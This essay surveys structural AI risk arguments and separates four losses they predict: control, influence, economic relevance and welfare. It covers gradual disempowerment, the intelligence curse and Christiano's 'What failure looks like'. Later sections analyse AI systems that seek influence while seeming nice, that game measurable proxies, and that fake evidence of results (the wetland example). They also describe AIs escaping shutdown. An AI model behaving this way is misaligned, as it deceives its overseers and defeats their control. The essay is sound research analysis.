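# What Structural AI Risk Arguments Say Humans Would Lose: Control, Influence, Economic Relevance or Welfare

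## Control, influence, economic relevance and welfare

Several well-known arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could disempower humanity describe a gradual process in which competing companies and states each hand more work and more decisions to machines, because those that hold back fall behind. These arguments belong to three families, called gradual disempowerment, influence-seeking AI and natural selection among AIs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, contrasts them with the conventional accounts of catastrophe, in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

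In this literature, "disempowerment" can mean that nobody can switch a machine off any more, that governments have stopped responding to what their citizens want, that hardly anyone has paid work, or that people cannot afford food. A critic who points out that people keep getting richer has a strong reply to the worry about food but may not have answered the worry about governments at all.

### Structural risk

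Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, for instance by forging a video, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, while technology often does its damage earlier, by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables pushed states towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring the war about and to widen it.

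Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking what would have happened if one person had acted differently. Without the malicious user, or with a more careful engineer, misuse or an accident becomes less likely. When the causes are structural, the level of risk stays roughly the same because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

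An accident can also have structural causes. In the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk and warns against counting "structural risks" as a separate category. The post accepts that some risks involve neither malice nor incompetence. Its main example is a group of stories in which capable, well-meaning people hand over control to AI systems step by step because they see no other way to stay competitive.

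In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), including Dafoe, define structural risks as harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. They leave these risks out of their technical programme, arguing that an AI developer can do little about problems that often require new norms or institutions.

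A structural risk argument derives a large harm from incentives and competition among many actors. This identifies the cause but leaves the loss largely unspecified. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include nuclear war, monopolies, worker displacement and the erosion of privacy, which are very different harms. Observation cannot yet settle what would be lost, at least for AI agents, meaning systems that act through software tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, described the structural risks of agents in March 2026 as still mostly theoretical. Arguments about these risks are therefore largely forecasts, so it matters which loss they predict.

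### The four losses

Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop a particular AI system or institution and have the order take effect. Influence is broader, and is how much people's wishes change what the economy, culture and the state do. Economic relevance is how much production and public revenue depend on human work. Welfare is how well people's lives go. Income, health and life expectancy measure welfare only in part, although they tend to move together. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that income per head correlates with longer lives, literacy and reported life satisfaction. Disempowerment can mean losing control, influence or economic relevance, so anyone who uses the word should say which they mean.

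A person can have one of these and lack another. A pensioner with a good state pension has welfare without economic relevance, since she lives comfortably although no employer depends on her work. She also has some influence, because she votes and politicians court pensioners. By contrast, a dictatorship depends on a conscript's labour, but he has no say in where the army marches or whether there should be a war.

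People can lose control of a system without losing influence, economic relevance or welfare. Suppose a town council buys an automated billing system for its waterworks, the supplier goes bankrupt, and nobody can find out how to correct the bills or stop them. The residents have lost control of that system, but they still have their jobs and elections, and their lives go on largely as before. Welfare can also fall on its own. In a bad epidemic, a free and fully employed population may suffer terribly even though its votes count as much as before and employers want its work more than ever.

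These cases show that the losses are distinct, but not that a whole society could suffer one without the others. The pensioner lives on what other people's work produces. The conscript has no influence alone, but an army of conscripts has some. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a government cannot antagonise its soldiers and police too far, because they may refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. If machines took over the soldiers' work, the soldiers would lose this influence along with their jobs. Losing economic relevance could therefore cause a loss of influence. Much of the dispute is about links of this kind, and the losses have to be distinguished before anyone can ask whether one leads to another.

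Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* divides the subject differently, into domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is a loss of influence on the largest scale. Incapacitation is close to a loss of welfare, though someone can have the capacity for a good life and still live badly. Bales's argument is not structural, because it concerns AI systems that actively seize power, but one of his cases shows how humanity could lose influence without losing welfare. In it, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and maintain a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. Humanity would be doing well but would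 have no say in nearly everything that happened. Bales mostly sets aside whether such a future would be bad, and he notes that it matters who loses control, since a cruel dictator losing it is different from a democracy losing it.

People who work on poverty have had the same trouble with the opposite word, "empowerment". Luttrell and Quiroz (2009), in *Understanding and Operationalising Empowerment*, argued that leaving the word undefined weakens it as a tool for analysis. They took it to mean, broadly, that people gain control over their own lives and become better able to act on the issues they themselves think important. A cash payment might help empower someone in this sense, or it might only raise their income.

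### Cause, outcome and harm

Understanding an argument requires knowing both which losses it mentions and what role each one plays, since the same loss can play different roles in different arguments. It may be the cause that starts a process, the outcome of that process, or the harm that makes the outcome bad.

Suppose three people all predict that machines will replace most workers. Anna thinks the workers will lose their wages and go hungry. For her, the loss of economic relevance is the cause and the loss of welfare is the harm. Ben thinks a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes will stop listening to them, which he considers bad however comfortable they are. His cause is the same as Anna's, but his harm is the loss of influence. Clara agrees with Ben about what the government will do, but she objects only because she expects a population without influence to suffer neglect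 eventually. For her, the loss of influence is an outcome of the loss of economic relevance, and the harm is the loss of welfare that follows.

Now suppose that the machines arrive and every displaced worker ends up with a higher income than before. Anna was wrong. Ben can accept the figures without changing his mind. Clara's position is more awkward, since she predicted neglect only at some later point, and a few good years fit her view about as well as they fit the view of someone who expects no trouble. To answer her, a critic would need a reason to think that the prosperity will last once the influence has gone. (Somebody else might hold that work is what gives a life its point. For that person, the loss of relevance would be the harm as well as the cause.)

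Published arguments are harder to sort than these. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered humans as unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and add that with enough disempowerment, people may be unable even to sustain themselves. This covers both influence and welfare, and readers have to work out from the rest of the paper whether hunger is the main harm Kulveit and colleagues fear or the extreme form of a harm that begins much earlier.

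### A town that stops living on wages

The four losses can occur separately, as a hypothetical town illustrates. The town's businesses bring in machines that do most of the work, and within several years the average resident's annual income doubles.

| Annual income per head | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 24,000 (60%) | 8,000 (10%) |
| Dividends and transfers | 16,000 (40%) | 72,000 (90%) |
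| Total | 40,000 | 80,000 |

According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

If prices have not changed and the dividends and transfers reach all households equally, welfare has risen, as far as income measures it. The assumption about households matters because the income of a family that lived only on wages would have fallen from 24,000 to 8,000, and the average would hide this. Economic relevance has fallen whether or not these assumptions hold. Human work used to bring in 60% of the town's income and now brings in 10%. If the town taxed all income at one rate, the share of its revenue that came from wages would also fall from 60% to 10%.

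The table does not show what has happened to the residents' influence, which depends on who sets the transfers. If the residents elect the council that sets them, they may have as much influence as they ever had. If a company in another city decides each year what to pay, they have very little, and they have reason to avoid annoying the company. The accounts look the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry about governments, that a state handing out wealth produced by machines no longer needs its citizens' taxes and gains economic leverage over the people it supports. Residents who receive dividends own the shares, but ownership gives them less influence if nothing they do with the shares changes anything. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano distinguishes wealth on paper from effective control over resources, and he imagines investors whose advisers manipulate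 them into believing that their money has had an effect.

Control depends on whether the town can reverse the change. If the council orders the machines in the waterworks to stop and rehires the old staff, the town has control of the machines if they stop. Christiano describes a loss of control in a military setting, where commanders issue an order and find it ignored. In an intermediate case, which a structural argument makes especially likely, the town keeps control but has strong reasons not to use it. The machines would stop at once, but the council never gives the order because the town would lose its customers to the neighbouring towns within a month.

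### Relative and absolute loss

A relative loss is a fall in someone's share of wealth or influence, which can happen even if they have more in total. An absolute loss is having less than before, in the worst case too little to meet basic needs. Wages in the town fell in both senses, from 60% to 10% of income and from 24,000 to 8,000. At 30% of the town's new total income, wages would still have been 24,000, so at any share between 30% and 60% the workers would have had a smaller share of income but more money than before.

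The same thing can happen to the residents as a whole. Suppose each resident's income doubles from 40,000 to 80,000, while the income of the company behind the machines rises from 10,000 to 720,000 per resident. The residents' share of the combined income falls from 80% to 10%, so they will lose most auctions for land, electricity or anything else sold to the highest bidder. This relative loss can become an absolute one. If the company's demand for land and power raises the yearly cost of food, housing and heating from 30,000 to 90,000, an income of 80,000 no longer covers it, and the residents are poorer than they were on 40,000.

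Kulveit and colleagues draw this distinction for the economy as a whole. Under relative disempowerment, humans keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but lose economic influence, perhaps during a boom that masks the change. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because they must compete with AI systems for scarce resources. But Kulveit and colleagues also illustrate absolute disempowerment by comparing humans to cattle on an industrial farm, with food and shelter provided by systems they neither understand nor influence. Those humans have enough to eat but no influence, so "absolute" is also ambiguous unless the writer specifies what is lost.

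The living-standards objection is that people have become better off and will continue to do so. It concerns welfare, mostly in absolute terms. Shah and colleagues argue that advanced AI could raise living standards across the world, and the same paper lists structural risks among the dangers, which is consistent. To judge the objection, we need to know which loss the proponents of structural risk arguments predict (control, influence, economic relevance or welfare), whether they treat it as the cause, the outcome or the harm, and whether evidence of past or future prosperity bears on that loss.

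## Gradual disempowerment and influence over society

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a revised version, *Position* (2025), that July. Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all, and whether they would continue to if machines did most of what people do now. Much of the earlier work on AI catastrophe had asked whether a machine might turn against the people who built it, but no AI system in their scenario has to scheme or disobey an order.

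### The six claims

The argument consists of six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
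3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the rest.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and together, humans will probably become disempowered, losing their command of resources and their influence over outcomes, and in the extreme even the ability to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe, a term for the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

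Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit alignment, which is deliberate, from implicit alignment, which comes from dependence on people. At a bakery, customers who dislike the bread can go elsewhere, which is explicit alignment. The owner also has to give the bakers a living wage and tolerable hours because the bakery can't make bread without them. This implicit alignment benefits the bakers whether or not anyone intended it, and it ends if the owner replaces them with machines. Explicit alignment then weakens too, because although customers can still go elsewhere, the former bakers have less to spend and their choices count for less with every shop in town.

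People who lose their work have less to spend, so their loss of influence as consumers follows almost directly. The claim that they would also lose influence over the state is a prediction about politics, because they would keep their votes. The government would have less incentive to listen to them once it no longer needed their taxes.

In this argument, people lose influence mainly because they lose economic relevance. The cause is a little wider than that, since the lay summary accompanying *Position* lists decision-making, art and even companionship alongside paid work as things machines could do more competitively. Paid work is still the most important to the argument, because it gives people both money and bargaining power. Loss of control plays little part. *Why do we need social singularity?* observes that gradual scenarios share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. This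 argument certainly depends on that assumption, because implicit alignment lasts only as long as machines need people.

The claims about existing bad incentives and links between systems explain why the loss would grow and why people might fail to stop it. The 80,000 Hours profile *Gradual disempowerment* gives the example of media companies that use AI to make ever more addictive content. The companies already had an incentive to do this, and AI makes them better at it. The links between systems could matter if, for example, voters ask the state to protect human jobs. Companies that gain from automation can spend part of their gains on changing policy and public opinion, and each success gives them more money to spend on further influence.

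### Relative and absolute versions

Kulveit and colleagues apply their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment to the economy, culture and the state. In the relative version for the economy, a boom masks the loss of influence, and they grant that quality of life may not fall. Welfare falls only in the absolute version. They still call the harm in the relative version an "enormous loss of human potential", which is a claim about what humanity could have become and can't be tested with household income data.

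In the relative version for culture, AI systems produce and pass on a growing share of stories, art and ideas, and people are minor participants. Kulveit and colleagues say that this is not obviously bad, which seems right, since most people already enjoy a culture they did almost nothing to create. In the absolute version, culture works against the people who live in it. A sympathetic review, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, picks out the best reason to expect this, which is that cultures have so far had to keep their members economically productive, and therefore alive. A creed against farming would die out with the farmers who followed it, but it could spread if machines did the farming.

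In the relative version, the state still functions, but its citizens influence it less and less. Life under it might feel like an improvement. In an August 2025 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said he expects politicians who rely on AI advisers to be more effective at first, and voters to feel better represented. In the absolute version, the state no longer needs its citizens and can neglect or repress them.

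Only the absolute versions predict lost welfare. Someone who expects relative disempowerment in all three domains expects people to lose influence while living at least as well as before, and would see a long economic boom as part of the forecast.

### What people want and what is good for them

Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want. This describes what the system produces, but influence depends on what it would produce if people wanted something else. Suppose a province's governor likes building libraries and its residents happen to want them. The province is well aligned, but the residents have no influence, because they would keep getting libraries even if they came to want swimming pools. An observer who only counted libraries could not detect this.

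The definition therefore makes influence and welfare easy to confuse. 80,000 Hours restates the six claims in terms of human "interests". To support the claim that today's systems are roughly aligned, it points out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived, which are facts about welfare. If these facts show that societal systems are aligned now, a critic can fairly ask why the same facts would not show it in twenty years.

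Kulveit and colleagues can reply that rising incomes would show that the systems were still benefiting people, but not why. Responding to the point that technology has usually improved human welfare, the lay summary of *Position* argues that societal systems stayed aligned only because thriving economies, states and cultures needed human participants. On that view, the theory and its opponents both predict the past two centuries of improvement, so the historical record gives less support to either side than it seems to.

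The abstracts use "interests" and "preferences" loosely. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues wrote of implicit alignment with "human interests", and in the next sentence of outcomes that fail to match "human preferences". The abstract of *Position* uses "human preferences" in both places. The two can differ, as when a smoker prefers to have a cigarette that is probably against his interests. Interests are close to welfare, while preferences are closer to influence, although the residents of the province had their preferences satisfied without influencing anything. The edit is weak evidence of a change in theory, because the lay summary for the same version goes back to "human interests" and adds "human flourishing".

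*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the argument's assumption that societal systems are aligned enough today for people to notice when they go wrong and correct them. If Kulveit and colleagues have overestimated this alignment, the essay argues, the rest of their argument needs to be re-examined, including their governance proposals. People who already have little influence over their society would have less of it to lose, but also fewer ways to prevent the loss.

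### From lost influence to unmet needs

Kulveit and colleagues move quickly from lost influence to people who cannot sustain themselves, and some readers move faster still. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks it unlikely that humans would survive the process for long. The lay summary of *Position* offers a reason, which is that the disempowerment would be global and permanent and that human flourishing takes a great deal of resources. But people without influence can be comfortable, as the relative versions concede. To get from lost influence to hunger, several further things have to be true:

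- Something that people need, such as land or energy, becomes scarce again in spite of all the growth.
- The cost of keeping people alive rises faster than their incomes.
- Nothing else protects their share, whether property law, habit or the goodwill of whoever makes the decisions.
- This happens everywhere, so that no country remains where people can live on better terms.
- People cannot recover their influence before the shortage becomes deadly.

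Extinction also requires the shortage to reach everyone, including the people who own the machines.

Duvenaud defends the premises about scarcity and cost in his interview with Wiblin. He expects the short run to look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services. He thinks a long and fairly pleasant period could follow in which people have little power but nobody has much reason to take more from them. In his view, the danger comes after the machine economy has doubled enough times to run short of some basic resource. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land while the wider society has begun to see this as decadent, because the same land and sunlight could run millions of digital minds.

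Some invented figures show how long the pleasant period could last. Suppose people have an average income of 80,000, which grows by 3% a year, and that food, housing and heating cost them 30,000, which grows by 6%. Over the first ten years, the amount they have left over rises from 50,000 to almost 54,000, and anyone who tracked only that amount would report steady progress. After that the surplus shrinks, and by the thirty-fifth year the necessities cost more than people earn. Anyone who also tracked the cost of necessities could have seen the warning from the start.

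The premise that nothing else would protect people is much harder to establish. A machine economy thousands of times larger than today's could keep every human alive for a tiny fraction of its output, and a few durable laws might secure that fraction. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive account of why people would not keep collecting some small rent forever. He calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and instead makes the weaker claim that people would be very vulnerable.

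A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong agreed that society's alignment with human interests probably relies on human labour and thought, but considered it more likely that power would end up with a few humans or with AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary way. If a few humans keep power, most people lose their influence but humanity as a whole does not, and those few have the means and motive to survive. The argument that many people would go hungry could still hold, but the argument for extinction would need further support.

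### Why states have needed their citizens

In the interview, Duvenaud emphasizes economic relevance more. He told Wiblin that Western states have treated people so well for the last two or three hundred years "because they've needed us". In his view, democracy owed less to moral enlightenment than to competition, since countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built more productive economies and better armies. That pressure disappears when machines can produce and fight in people's place.

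Duvenaud also describes a pressure in the other direction. People without work would have only activism left, and plenty of time for it. A state can tolerate civil disobedience while most people have jobs to go to, but he doubts that one could survive if 30% or 40% of the population were free to block roads all day. The state would also no longer need to let people move about freely so that they could get to work. He therefore expects any party in power, whatever it promised, to restrict its citizens because competition leaves it little choice. Wiblin remarked that it was odd that people would lose their political power because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud accepted the description.

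Duvenaud gives another reason for liberalism to weaken. People who earn their living do not usually make their neighbours poorer by earning more. But if everyone lives on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to each person, and the total is fixed, one group can get more only if another gets less, so each has a motive to silence the rest. Duvenaud concedes that the total may not be fixed, because people could campaign together to increase it.

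The historical claim seems too simple as it stands. Slave owners needed their slaves and feudal lords needed their peasants, and in neither case did need produce good treatment, let alone influence. What helped in the industrial period was probably a need for workers who could read, use their judgement and change employers, and whom it was expensive to coerce. If this is right, people could lose influence well before machines replace them all, since it would be enough for machines to take over the skilled work. On the other side, rich countries treat pensioners rather well without needing their labour. (Duvenaud could reply that pensioners have working relatives, and that every worker expects to become one.)

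Duvenaud defines "doom" broadly, as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. He puts its probability by 2100 at 70–80%. When Wiblin asked what the figure would be if he thought a future of flourishing, competing, alien minds was a good one, he said 5% or 10%. Most of his pessimism therefore depends on his judgement about which futures are worth having. He wants existing humans, or something like them, to decide what happens to the rest of the universe, so he would protect their influence and leave them to choose how to use it.

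### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from the same cause but predict a different harm. They argue that powerful actors (states, companies and large bureaucracies) care about ordinary people for two reasons. People provide a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful stay in power. AI that can replace human labour removes the first reason. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than more diversified economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals has no financial reason to build schools, and Drago and Laine expect a government that gets its money from AI companies to be in much the same position. They acknowledge exceptions to the resource curse, such as Norway and Oman,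 but think AI would be worse than oil because it does not run out and can also replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still has to employ.

Drago and Laine use schools to answer the common reply that some jobs are safe because people want a human to do them. They accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher for their children, but say this doesn't protect the job, because the incentive to pay for the school disappears. A state that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income might also fall behind states that left the money with the companies.

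Drago and Laine predict lost welfare directly. They expect that, by default, most people would be unable to support themselves, and would at best depend on charity from the powerful and at worst get no help. Kulveit and colleagues treat this outcome as the extreme case. If people whose work had lost its value went on living well for a long time, that would be strong evidence against Drago and Laine's forecast.

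"Gradual Disempowerment" considers the objection that AI might bring abundance. It agrees that abundance could leave people alive and comfortable despite inequality and lost power, and that this would be good. But it replies that nobody should trust an arrangement in which they have no power to remain stable in the long run, and that more fulfilling futures may be available. The first reply treats lost influence as dangerous because it may reduce welfare later, while the second treats it as a loss even if welfare never falls, so evidence that prosperity was secure would answer only the first.

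Drago and Laine recognise that incentives do not determine what a society will do, so they need a reason to think that states will follow their incentives. They draw on a model by McInnes and colleagues (2024), in which states cannot choose freely among forms of society because those that compete badly lose out to their rivals. A new technology can make it possible to build societies in which people live better than ever, but also make a harsher kind of society more competitive, and states may then have to adopt the harsher kind. McInnes and colleagues give the example of bronze, which was effective in war but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

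In this model, the outcome depends on whether AI is more like bronze or more like iron. Drago and Laine fear it is more like bronze, so they recommend building tools that make people more productive and distributing AI as widely as possible. In the model, their forecast also relies heavily on rivalry between states. If states agreed on a common tax on AI companies, or one state no longer had serious rivals, a harsher society would not gain the advantage that is supposed to force it on everyone else.

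### AI systems that still shut down

In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) addresses the natural objection that people could turn the machines off. GideonF assumes that engineers know how to build AI systems, including very powerful ones, that shut down on request and don't try to prevent it, then asks how humanity could still permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit were mentors for the draft, but the views are GideonF's own.

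In some of the draft's eight pathways, people lose the off switch. Owners might give it up because they come to see their AI systems as friends or as beings with rights, or because they fear a hacker will use it. A legislature might grant AI systems a right not to be shut down. Developers under pressure might build more powerful systems that the old method no longer keeps shutdownable. These pathways are plausible enough, but in each, people lose control as well as influence.

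The pathways in which the switch still works are more instructive. In one, people depend so heavily on automated organisations for food, power and medicine that stopping them would be a catastrophe, and no backup could take over. In another, a company that ever uses its veto falls behind those that never do, so the veto exists but goes unused. GideonF then turns to coordination, since either problem would be manageable if everyone stopped at once. Each owner does best if all the others shut down while it carries on and takes their business before it thinks about stopping. All the owners can see this, so they all carry on. This has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off.

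People in this situation control every AI system but have almost no influence over what the systems do together. GideonF does not count the situation as permanent, however long it lasts, while coordination remains possible. Even a bad century would therefore not be a final loss if people could still sign a treaty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction. In its account, permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to regain it, and people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout.

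Off-switches may stop working before gradual disempowerment has run its course. Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is one in which humanity gets some way into gradual disempowerment and then fails at alignment after all, or suffers a faster takeover. He still considers conventional research on loss of control badly underfunded.

### How much influence people have now

In the comments on GideonF's draft, David Manheim objected that "disempowerment" implies losing something people currently have, and that nobody had specified what it was. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to switch off a particular data centre, they could not reliably make it happen, and even a large majority could not do so quickly. He added that power was concentrated before AI arrived, and that AI has so far had little to do with it.

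Krueger disputed the last point. He thought it was wrong about recent years, and about earlier ones too if AI is grouped with older techniques for modelling people and turning money into influence. He tends to see gradual disempowerment as the continuation of a historical trend, but said his co-author Duvenaud would stress that things change once humans become redundant. On Krueger's view, traces of the process should already be visible in how money affects politics and culture. The present could look entirely healthy if Duvenaud is right, because the conditions that keep societies aligned are still in place.

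Vladimir Nesov asked in the same discussion which civilisation people were supposed to steer. A human society might govern itself, with ample resources, inside a much larger civilisation of AI systems that it does not control. These people may well be disempowered by GideonF's definition, but not by Nesov's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is closer to GideonF's view. It treats gradual disempowerment as a loss of control by humanity as a whole, where control means the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. People can lose that capacity without any machine ignoring an order, so what the paper calls a loss of control is a loss of influence.

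*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote, studies how individuals use AI chatbots. It introduces "situational disempowerment", which happens when, for example, somebody relies on an AI system in a way that leads her to act against her own values. The study uses competition to connect this to the larger argument. If people working with AI produce things that fit human values less well than what people produce alone, but do it faster and more cheaply, they will still win the work. More of what the economy and culture produce will then drift from what people value, even with a human taking part at every step. Implicit alignment would fail even though people still had jobs, a possibility that arguments based only on economic relevance don't cover.

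Duvenaud and his co-authors regard the theory as unfinished. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he was an amateur in history and economics and hoped to provoke the professionals into doing better. He also said that Turan was helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He thought claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" were still very vague and hard to test, because testing them would require defining what it means for a group to want something and working out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

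## Influence-seeking AI and the loss of control

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* in 2019, almost six years before Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment. He thought a real AI catastrophe would probably differ from the usual picture of one powerful, malicious system taking its makers by surprise. He predicts a different loss in each of the post's two parts. In Part I, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In Part II, training produces AI systems that seek power, and people lose control of them, to the point where an army may ignore its commanders.

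Both parts describe what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. They also assume that AI is in wide use before anything goes badly wrong. Christiano wrote in the comments that in his median outcome, people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Christiano traces both parts to how developers train AI systems and decide which ones to use, and neither part depends on people losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect people to lose influence mainly because nobody needs their work any more.

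### Part I: getting what we can measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work, and use those. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure that in the short term. *What failure looks like* lists several pairs like this, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well. The argument then goes as follows:

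1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Other goals require an understanding of why an action would help.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal.
3. Companies, police forces and governments give AI systems measurable proxies for what they want, such as profit in place of value to customers.
4. With enough optimisation, the proxies come apart from the aims behind them. Complaints about the police fall because the police suppress them, and profits rise because companies manipulate their customers.
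5. People correct the proxies for a while. As the systems grow more complex, the corrections become too difficult for human reasoning, so AI systems take over this work too, and they also pursue measurable goals.
6. Eventually, anyone who attempts a large reform is working against millions of systems that would score worse if it succeeded.

At the end of this process, people still have wishes and argue about the future, but what they want no longer determines where society goes. Many sense that something is wrong but cannot say what. A state that slowed the process would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, which is why the argument counts as structural.

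Current models already game their proxies on a small scale. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding, where a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Every model did this at non-negligible rates in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most and Claude models least. These results support the fourth step. The fifth is easier to dispute, because it requires the difficulty of making corrections to grow faster than people's tools improve. One commenter on Christiano's post expected Part I to be solved by default because people could use capable AI systems to strengthen their own reasoning.

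Even if all six steps are right, people might recover later. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, pointed out that the AI systems in Part I do not directly cause human extinction, so the story describes an existential catastrophe only if humanity gets stuck. Clarke gave five reasons why it might:

- Each company or government does better in the short run by using the systems.
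- The people who profit from them lobby against restrictions.
- It is unclear whether things are going badly, because people are better off than before.
- Society comes to depend on the systems.
- The systems themselves resist attempts to change them.

Rohin Shah, who led the Google DeepMind paper on technical safety, thought dependence and resistance were the strongest of these.

One of Clarke's historical comparisons is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the other chiefs were getting them, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, and the Māori lost much of their control over their own future. An accurate survey of Māori living standards in the early years might well have found an improvement, but it would have been a poor guide to what came later.

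### Wealth on paper

Christiano agrees with those who expect living standards to rise at first, writing of Part I that "people really will be getting richer for a while." But his list of easy and hard goals distinguishes wealth on paper from effective control over resources, so rising wealth would not by itself show that people have that control.

Suppose Maria's shares rise in value from 100,000 to 1 million. She spends 50,000 on a new kitchen, and the builders have to deliver it because she can see whether it is there. She then gives 50,000 to restore a wetland, through an automated adviser whose developers trained it to maximise its clients' reported satisfaction. She receives photographs, a chart of returning birds and a letter of thanks from the local school. But no one has restored the wetland, and faking this evidence cost much less than the restoration would have. Maria's money bought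 what she wanted only where she could check the result.

If Part I is right, many people would be in Maria's position. Their private consumption would go on improving, because buyers can check it. Their ability to use money to change a company, a political party or a landscape would decay, because the results are harder to check. Household income would then be a fairly good measure of the part of their wealth that still worked. (Christiano also lists the appearance of prosperity among the goals that the systems optimise for, which raises a separate doubt about the figures.)

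Part I is rather hard to refute because it predicts that the people living through it will be richer and mostly unable to tell what has gone wrong. Christiano concedes that thoughtful observers would disagree about whether the situation was bad at all. They could reasonably ask whether the AI systems' goals were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. But Maria's case suggests a test. Someone could go and look for the wetland, since income data can't show whether it is still there.

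The boom might also be short. In the comments, Christiano said he expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before technology accelerated explosively, so the period in Part I could look brief to an onlooker, with a takeover perhaps a year or so later. He focused on this period because he thought it contained the last chances to prevent the outcome. The living-standards objection better fits a future in which people stay comfortable for generations, and Christiano did not expect Part I to last that long.

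### Part II: why power-seeking systems score well

Part II is about patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples outside AI include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern exists, it tends to spread through a large system unless something competes with or suppresses it. The arguments about natural selection among AIs apply this idea to whole populations of competing systems.

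In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to turn observations into actions. Training tries a very large number of policies and keeps those that score well. If some of these policies encode a good understanding of the world, they can take into account that a high score leads to deployment and that deployment brings influence. A policy that aims at influence then scores well by doing the task, just as a policy that aims at the task does, so developers cannot tell the two apart by their scores.

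Christiano argues that giving more power to AI systems that "seem nice" may only teach an influence-seeking system to seem nicer. A bank would face the same problem with a trainee who plans to steal from the vault once he has the keys. He needs a promotion to get them, so he arrives on time and makes no mistakes, just like an honest trainee. If the bank begins to reward trainees for seeming honest, he has a reason to seem more honest than anyone else. People can suppress influence-seeking systems while they understand more than the systems do. After that they need AI to do the suppressing, and that AI can become influence-seeking too.

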